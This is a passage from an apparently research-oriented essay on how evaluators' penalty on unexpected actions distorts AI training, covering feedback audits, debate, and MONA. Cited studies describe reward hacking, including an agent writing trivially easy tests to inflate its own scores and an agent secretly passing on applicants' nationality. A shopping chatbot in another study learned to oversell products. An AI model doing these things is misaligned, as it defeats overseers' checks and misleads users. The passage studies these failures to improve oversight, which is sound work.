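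Narrowing gave no consistent gain on harder competition problems, which may be partly because the sampling method doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition. But training on checkable answers raised one model's accuracy on 120 such problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers reached 18.4% by letting the original model write and substituting the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. When they kept the same opening word but used the original model's first choice at the later disagreements, accuracy was only 14.7%. So much of the improvement depended on tokens the original model did not rank first. A penalty on surprise would discourage those choices, though some may have been close seconds.

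### When surprise is a fair guide to error

So far the evaluator has known how good each action is, so any deduction for surprise has been a mistake. An evaluator who can't judge an unexpected action may reasonably treat surprise as a clue that it is wrong. If the evaluator penalizes 100 surprising actions and 90 are errors, 10 of the penalties fall on correct actions. If only 30 are errors, 70 do.

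Whether the penalty is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. Suppose an error loses L compared with the familiar action and a correct surprise gains G. If e is the share of surprising actions that are errors, rejecting them all pays when eL > (1 − e)G, or

e > G/(G + L)

If an error lowers the chance of winning by as much as a correct surprise raises it, the threshold error rate is 50%. If an error lowers it by 0.20 and a correct surprise raises it by 0.05, the threshold is 20%, so rejecting every surprise is better on average even when 70 of 100 are correct. Rejecting every surprise can be the right policy for a surgical robot. When an agent searches for a proof that a machine will check, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, so the threshold is close to 100%.

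We can use the same figures to estimate a sensible value for k. If 90% of surprising moves are errors, a surprising move is worse than the familiar one by 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.175 on average. Dividing this by the 8 nats of extra surprise gives a k of 0.022, about the value in the example. If only 30% are errors, the average shortfall is 0.025 and k should be 0.003. An evaluator who learned k in the first situation and kept using it in the second would penalise surprise seven times too heavily.

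The share of surprising actions that are errors is likely to fall as an agent overtakes its evaluator. A beginner surprises the evaluator mostly by blundering, and training removes the blunders. A stronger agent more often surprises the evaluator by finding something better, as professional Go players did to a lesser degree after 2016. Evaluators also rely on surprise most when they can't judge quality directly, which happens more often as the agent surpasses them.

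Greater ability can also move the share in the other direction. An agent that trains hard against a flawed scorer may find surprising ways to score well without doing the task. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) defend the pull towards the reference model, arguing that removing it can lead to this kind of exploitation. So a developer can't infer the share from the agent's skill alone, and has to check a sample of surprising actions.

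The degree of surprise may also help separate useful steps from noise. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found both useful exploratory tokens and noise among those to which a model gave low probability, but the useful ones had higher probabilities on average. Its method filters out the least likely tokens and protects the rest, which raised accuracy by 2.66% over the methods it was compared with. This suggests that a cutoff may work better than penalizing all surprise, although a cutoff would also remove anything as improbable as move 37.

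### A weight that varies

The model assumes that k is constant. Among the judge models that compared short stories, the sign of k differed between the two model families, though most of the estimates were compatible with zero. The people who trained the virtual dog showed no evidence of a positive k when they could see that an unexpected route was an improvement. A developer therefore has to estimate k for the particular evaluator, task and question.

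The penalty may not rise in a straight line either. People may react to a chance of 1 in 10,000 much as they do to 1 in 100. If the penalty in the board-game example stopped growing at 1 in 100, it would be 0.068 instead of 0.16, still enough to outweigh the gain of 0.05. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites research in which the quality of generated text fell when the text was too likely as well as too unlikely, whereas a constant k always penalizes the most likely text least.

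For written reasoning, S may also be a poor measure of how new a strategy is. Lee and colleagues conclude that high surprise mostly reflects rare phrasing or unusual numbers, and seldom a different line of reasoning. If so, an ordinary strategy written in odd notation could be penalized much more than a new one written in plain words.

### Evaluators who grow used to a strategy

Evaluators become less surprised by a move as they see it more often. In the board-game example, the better move wins once the evaluator expects it more than about one time in 41. But biased training makes the move rarer, so the evaluator has fewer chances to get used to it. If the agent trains against a reward model, the expectations stay fixed until somebody collects new judgements and retrains the reward model.

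Experts' expectations can change a lot. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of 300 years of Go games, in which human moves matched those of a superhuman program much more often after such programs became public in 2017.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in the laboratory. Participants chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points, where the best routes began with losses. Only one of 600 people in all-human groups discovered this strategy. Another 15 groups started with five people and three trained programs. Each later generation saw the average scores of some earlier players, picked one player and copied that player's moves. In the first of these generations, 90% picked a program,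 though nobody told them which players were programs. Nine of the 15 groups still used the strategy in the last generation, long after the programs had gone.

Someone rating the opening losses one by one would probably have marked them as errors. These participants accepted the losses because they could see the final scores, and 87% chose the highest-scoring player available. The experiment is good evidence that seeing results can overcome an expectation, but it does not show that exposure alone would.

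### Strategies the agent never tries

If the reference model gives an action zero probability, the formula keeps it at zero whatever score the action gets. Language models rarely give exactly zero, but *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes answers that are possible in principle from those an agent will produce in practice. An answer with a probability of 0.0001 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts, but a 0.16% chance in 16 attempts. No evaluator can reward or penalise an answer until it appears, so the absence of a good strategy is weak evidence that the evaluator is biased.

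An agent can stop using a strategy because it becomes less likely to take the first step. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tracked models during training on arithmetic problems with several kinds of solution. For the alternative solutions, the largest drop in probability came at the first number, which determined the kind of solution. When the researchers inserted a valid beginning into the model's own failed attempts, the model completed 17.6% of them correctly. If an evaluator penalised only an unusual first step, the agent might abandon a strategy that it could still carry out.

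Rare strategies can also become common. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each before training, but could reliably solve them within 16 attempts afterward. Perhaps it built the solutions from smaller steps that were each likely enough to try. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that training first increased the number of problems a model could solve in 1,024 attempts, then only made it more reliable on those problems. A penalty on surprise might do the most damage during the first phase.

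### When the task's own reward offsets the penalty

Many agents also receive a reward from the task itself. If this reward adds w times the quality to the score, the total is (1 + w)q(a) − kS(a). In the board-game example, the better move scores higher when (1 + w) × 0.05 exceeds 0.16, so w must be above 2.2. A smaller task reward would narrow the gap but not reverse it.

Some developers go further and reward surprising solutions when the answer is right. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems. Ordinary training made the model about 70% less likely to propose a tentative idea and 80% less likely to abandon a line of reasoning and go back. When training included a bonus for correct solutions to which the reference model assigned a low probability, the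 trained model solved 36% of the problems within 32 attempts, compared with 29% without the bonus.

In the model, such a bonus makes k negative for correct answers. If k = −b, the exponent 1 + k/b is zero, and all equally good answers become equally likely, however rare they were before. The reward correction in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is meant to do this. The bonus has to depend on a reliable check of correctness, because a negative k for every action would also reward nonsense.

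A task reward without such a bonus may preserve the best strategy and still lose the others. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families on checkable answers, without human preferences. Under five common training methods, the models came to rely on a single strategy, and their accuracy improved for a while, then fell sharply. The formula for the best policy predicts no such narrowing among equally rewarded strategies, but real training uses limited samples and can drift towards whichever strategy gets ahead. Prompting the models with several solution methods and balancing progress among them prevented the collapse. Strategies can therefore narrow even when k is zero, so a developer who sees this happen can't assume that a penalty on surprise is the cause.

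## Collecting feedback that separates surprise from error

A developer can't use ratings alone to estimate k, the weight an evaluator gives to surprise, because an action can get a low score either for being bad or for being unexpected. If the task has a reliable outcome check, two extra questions and some planted test cases are enough to distinguish these two causes.

### Asking for the expectation first

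The evaluator should say what they expect before they see what the agent did. The developer shows them the situation, hides the action, and asks them to divide 100 points among the actions the agent might take, keeping some for "something else". An action that gets 5 points has a surprise of −ln(0.05), or 3.00. If the agent does something the evaluator didn't list, the points for "something else" give only a minimum for its surprise, since many actions share them.

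The question should be about what the evaluator expects the agent to do, because someone who has played against a program for months may expect moves from it that they would never choose themselves. Asking after the agent has acted is less reliable, since people who know what happened tend to believe they expected it.

Some experiments on AI advice already collect similar data. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recorded each person's choice before showing them the AI's suggestion. The researchers could therefore identify people who kept a wrong answer after the AI offered the right one, which is close to rejecting a surprising but correct answer.

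Stating a prediction could itself affect the rating, if evaluators feel they have to defend what they predicted. To check for this, the developer can skip the prediction question for a random half of the evaluators and see whether that half rejects fewer actions.

### Two ratings and a way to abstain

After the evaluator has seen the action, the developer asks how surprising it was and, separately, how good it was for the task. The second question needs a "can't tell" option. One useful example is *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, in which participants could choose to "do more research" instead of giving a verdict. Those who did were then asked whether they thought the AI was wrong or whether they just needed more information.

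Asking evaluators what they think the agent was doing also helps. If an evaluator says "it took a wrong turn" about a robot that took a shortcut, the evaluator has misread the action, and the developer can treat the low rating as a sign of surprise rather than error.

Brain signals don't come with separate ratings of surprise and error, but a researcher can ask evaluators for both on some calibration trials. If the decoder's output rises with the surprise ratings among actions that everyone agrees were correct, the decoder is picking up surprise.

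### Planting cases with known answers

Ordinary calibration data contains few correct answers that surprise evaluators, or wrong answers that they expect, so the developer has to add some. Questions that people usually get wrong are a good source of both. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each and tried them on a separate group of students. The students got 47% right on average, with an average confidence of 64.3%. On the hardest question, only 19% chose the right answer. If an agent answers that question correctly, it will contradict what most people believe, whereas a wrong answer will match their own mistake. The best questions are ones people get wrong with high confidence, because neither answer will greatly surprise someone who is guessing.

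Automatic checkers need test cases too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) makes them by rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning, such as writing 1/2 as 0.5. A checker that accepts one form and rejects the other has certainly made a mistake, and nobody has to judge the case. The paper also rewrites answers in ways that do change the meaning, to find wrong answers that the checker accepts. It counts crashes separately, so that a checker gets no credit for rejecting a wrong answer it failed to process.

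Each evaluator should see a planted case only once, mixed in with ordinary work, because the surprise wears off.

### A small audit

Suppose a developer collects ratings on 1,000 actions, checks every outcome, and calls an action unexpected if the evaluator had given it fewer than 10 points. The counts below are invented.

| | Actions | Approved | Can't tell | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correct action | 700 | 651 | 14 | 35 |
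| Correct surprise | 50 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Expected error | 50 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Unexpected error | 200 | 10 | 30 | 160 |

*Checking the Checkers* defines the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses that a checker rejects. Here the rate is 40% (20/50) for correct surprises and 5% (35/700) for expected correct actions. The overall rate of 7.3% (55/750) looks tolerable because most of the correct actions were expected. If the form had offered no "can't tell" option and the undecided evaluators had rejected those actions, the rate for correct surprises would have been 70% (35/50).

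These evaluators respond to both error and surprise. They reject 5% of actions that are correct and expected, but 40% of those that are wrong but expected and 40% of those that are correct but unexpected. To estimate k, the developer needs numerical ratings and has to measure how much they fall per nat of surprise among actions of equal quality.

Fifty correct surprises are barely enough, because the standard error of the 40% figure is about 7 points, so the true rate could easily be from 26% to 54%. With only ten, the range would be about 9% to 71%.

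When checking every outcome is impractical, the developer can check every unexpected action and a random fifth of the expected ones, then multiply the counts from that fifth by five. The choice of which actions to check must not depend on the evaluators' verdicts, because a developer who checks only approved actions will never find a correct one that the evaluators rejected.

### Surprising cases without a check

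For some actions, there is no outcome check, or its result will arrive too late. If the evaluator didn't expect such an action and can't explain what is wrong with it, the developer should send it for review and leave it out of training until it has been reviewed. In the audit, 15 of the 45 unexpected actions marked "can't tell" were correct (one in three), compared with 20 of the 180 that evaluators rejected (one in nine). A reviewer with limited time would therefore find more correct actions by starting with the undecided cases.

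An evaluator's confidence is another useful guide to whether their judgement is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge statements about little-known technologies after reading a debate between two AI models. The judgements were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Even at 85 or above, a quarter were wrong, so high confidence shouldn't exempt a surprising case from review altogether.

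Reviewers should give their verdicts independently. When people in the same study discussed the debate in groups, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. In panels of three copies of one AI model, judges who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. A reviewer who alone recognises that something surprising is correct is therefore more likely to abandon that judgment in a panel of similar reviewers.

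### Ways to improve the feedback itself

An audit measures the problem without fixing it. The possible remedies have different requirements and fail in different ways:

| Remedy | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the consequences | Outcomes that arrive soon, or a good simulator | The simulator may share the evaluator's mistaken expectations |
| Reward outcomes instead of steps | A reliable check of the final result | It rewards lucky guesses and gives little guidance on hard tasks |
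| Let evaluators explore alternatives | Time and a way to try them out | Evaluators may try only what they already had in mind |
| Explain the action | An explanation that helps people judge it | A persuasive explanation can also sell a wrong answer |
| Add an opposing critic | A critic with better judgement than the evaluator | A poor critic can argue against a correct surprise |

### Waiting for consequences

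In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. They trained one version on feedback given right after the conversation and another on feedback given after a simulated purchase showed whether the product met the customer's needs.

They then tested both versions with 200 people. Straight after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the version with immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the rating for the immediate-feedback version fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. Regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively. The immediate-feedback version had learned to make products sound better than they were.

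This is good evidence that hindsight corrects misplaced approval, but only indirect evidence about correct surprises, because the study didn't measure how people react to good advice that sounds wrong. The same delay should help with such advice, as it did for participants in the network game who accepted early losses after seeing final scores.

Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes with a language model, which also played the customer during training. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect, but it must not have access to the conversation, or the chatbot could benefit from influencing its forecast. A simulator that has learned only from familiar strategies could also wrongly predict that a new one will fail, and the evaluator would then reject it with more confidence than before.

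### Rewarding outcomes or steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, whereas a step reward scores each move or line of reasoning along the way. Outcome rewards have an advantage when a correct step surprises the evaluator, because nobody has to approve the step. However, *VeriGate* (2026) explains that they don't show which steps helped. Step rewards do, but they usually come from learned models that can be biased.

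According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that rewarding final answers was enough to make the answers accurate, but that models also needed feedback on steps to reason correctly. Later attempts to reward steps have had mixed results. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many kinds of step reward on three sizes of model and found none that worked.

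In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), models trained with simple step rewards failed in a way that can look like caution. They learned to write short, conservative analyses that contained little the scoring model would mark down, and then reached wrong answers. Scoring models can also rate familiar-looking errors too highly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that they often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, and traced this partly to training data in which most steps are correct.

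Outcome rewards have the opposite weakness, because they also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to work. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) came with poor reasoning, and it describes these answers as lucky guesses. But its graders awarded points by how many steps of a standard solution each answer covered. A sound but unusual solution would cover few of those steps, so some of the "lucky guesses" may have been sound solutions that the graders didn't expect. Anyone who scores reasoning this way should have a second grader read the low-scoring correct answers without the standard solution.

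### Letting evaluators explore alternatives

An evaluator who can try other actions may discover that the one they expected was worse than the agent's. In chess, they could play out both moves against a strong program before rating either. I know of no experiment that tests whether this makes evaluators less likely to reject correct actions that surprise them.

The nearest evidence comes from *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), which extended the TAMER method. When trainers gave negative feedback, they also told the agent which action would have been better. The agent learned faster as a result, even when the feedback was of lower quality. However, the method assumes that the suggested alternative is better. If a trainer punished a surprising but good action and suggested the familiar one instead, the agent would learn the wrong lesson faster. The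 outcomes of both the original action and the alternative therefore need to be checked.

### Explanations and critics

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's calculations came to like moves they hadn't considered. Those moves were good, but an explanation can be just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 saw different supporting material:

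| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Only showing the arguments for and against raised acceptance of right answers while clearly lowering acceptance of wrong ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of each kind, so a gap has to be about 14 points to reach twice its standard error. None of the gaps in the last column is that large. The rise from 60.4% to 75.0% is just large enough, which is mildly encouraging for correct answers that surprise evaluators, since evaluators need help accepting those.

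Other results suggest that the danger is real. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people with no AI experience followed an AI's wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time when these came with a text explanation, compared with 36.9% for people with AI experience.

An opposing critic gives the evaluator reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to believe it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared AI debates to sessions with a single AI adviser that argued for one side. Among people who held mainstream views on COVID-19, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a session with the adviser.

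The experiment by Carro and colleagues is closer to the problem of surprise, because about half of their judges began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed, and so found the truth unexpected. Across all judges, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because switching to random guesses would have raised accuracy to 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, so 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance.

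AI judges did worse. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false beliefs, it chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instructions, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. So a developer can't assume that a debate will help an AI evaluator accept something it doesn't expect.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that when debate helps, it mostly stops judges from approving wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points. Critics are therefore more useful for catching convincing errors than for stopping judges from rejecting correct but surprising moves. A critic told to find fault will usually find plenty to criticise in a strange move, so someone should also be asked to defend it.

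### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Sometimes the evaluator's values are fine and the mistake lies in what they think happened. Lang and Forré's theory in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* attributes feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believes they saw. It describes behaviour by a list of features that matter to the evaluator. The true value of the behaviour and the evaluator's rating are then

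value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

rating = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

Here λ₁ is how strongly the first feature is present, ε₁ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R₁ is how much the evaluator likes it. The developer knows the ratings and wants to find the values of R. If the developer also knows the evaluator's beliefs, finding R means solving a set of simultaneous equations.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns code with a security flaw. In a simplified version with invented ratings, only whether the code works and whether it has a flaw matter. An evaluator rates one working program 3 because they miss its flaw, and another −2 because they notice its flaw. The evaluator believed the first program was working code without a flaw, so its rating implies that working code is worth 3. The second rating then implies that a flaw is worth −5. The first program's true value is therefore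 3 − 5 = −2, although it was rated 3.

The same reasoning could keep a surprising but correct move from being treated as an error. Suppose a Go player rates a move −4 because they believe it gives away territory. The rating reflects what the player thinks of giving away territory, so it isn't evidence against the move if the move doesn't give any away.

The method can recover the evaluator's values if the behaviours they rate are varied enough. They are varied enough if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed they saw in the rated examples. If the evaluator had never noticed a flaw in any program, no number of ratings would reveal how much they dislike flaws, and an algorithm could even assign flaws a positive value. Prior knowledge can sometimes fill this gap, for example if two features are known to have opposite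 values.

Lang and Forré present a theory and report no experiments. They suggest using a language model's internal representations for the features, and prompting it to think like a typical evaluator to estimate the beliefs, but they describe this as preliminary. An error in those estimates would put the blame on the wrong feature. The theory also helps little with an evaluator who understands what the agent did and marks it down for being odd, because that evaluator has no false belief to correct.

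### The case for foreseeable behaviour

So far the aim has been to remove the penalty on surprise, but there are also reasons to keep some of it. If an agent does something nobody understands and gets a high score, it may have found a brilliant strategy or a flaw in the scoring. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that people often won't be able to tell which.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for all the rewards that follow it, so the agent can learn a long plan that no one foresaw. Under myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), an action earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through actions whose usefulness the overseer can recognise.

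In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program, which was scored on those tests. As an invented example, suppose careful and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being valid, and the program then earns 0.6 on the careful tests or 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.5 and 1.9, and so favours trivial tests. MONA compares only the validity scores, which are both 0.9, so it doesn't favour them. In the actual experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write tests that were too easy, while the MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

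MONA removes good surprises along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because its merits surprised people. In early 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, where they thought developers could still detect and fix most cheating. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step.

This advice conflicts with the case for waiting for consequences. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval score depend on simulated outcomes in a loan-application task, the agent went back to secretly passing on applicants' nationality, which it was supposed to ignore. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) points out more generally that the more approval depends on outcomes, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. If the outcome check is sound, as in Go, judging in hindsight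 lets the agent keep its discoveries. If the agent might be able to corrupt the check, relying on the overseer's foresight is safer, even though the overseer will reject some good ideas.

Robot planners make a similar trade-off more openly. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) fits a model to people's scores of robot plans, so that a robot can estimate how far a plan departs from what they expect. The robot then minimises

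cost + w × distance from the expected plan

where w is the weight on predictability. Suppose a shortcut takes 6 minutes but has a distance of 5, while the expected route takes 10 minutes and has a distance of 0. The robot takes the shortcut if 6 + 5w is less than 10, so w must be below 0.8. Near a hospital bed the designer might choose a higher w, and in an empty warehouse a lower one.

*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) assumes that people revise their expectations after each action they see the robot take. If the robot makes one unexpected turn and then continues sensibly, only the turn counts against it.

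A developer who wants predictable behaviour should use an explicit weight like this and keep it out of the correctness rating. They can then see what they give up for predictability and reduce the weight later. Neither is possible when the penalty is hidden in the evaluators' judgements.

### Why a bonus for surprise doesn't fix the problem

Strange mistakes can become more rewarding than correct actions if the agent gets a bonus for surprise, meant to cancel the penalty, whether or not the action is correct. Suppose a correct action gets a reward of 1, an error gets 0, and every action gets a bonus of 0.3 times its surprise. A correct action that the evaluator expected with a probability of 0.5 gets 1.21 in total, while an error expected with a probability of 0.01 gets 1.38. In the audit above, 200 of the 250 unexpected actions were errors, so errors would have received most of the bonus.

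*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) pairs its bonus with a solver that can verify a model's reasoning on logic puzzles. The reward includes 0.60 for accuracy, 0.40 for novel deductions and 0.30 for consistency with the final solution, and it subtracts 0.15 for contradictions. Because these terms are summed, a solution with a wrong answer can apparently still be rewarded for novelty. Giving the bonus only when the final answer passes the check, as Maniparambil and colleagues did, prevents this.
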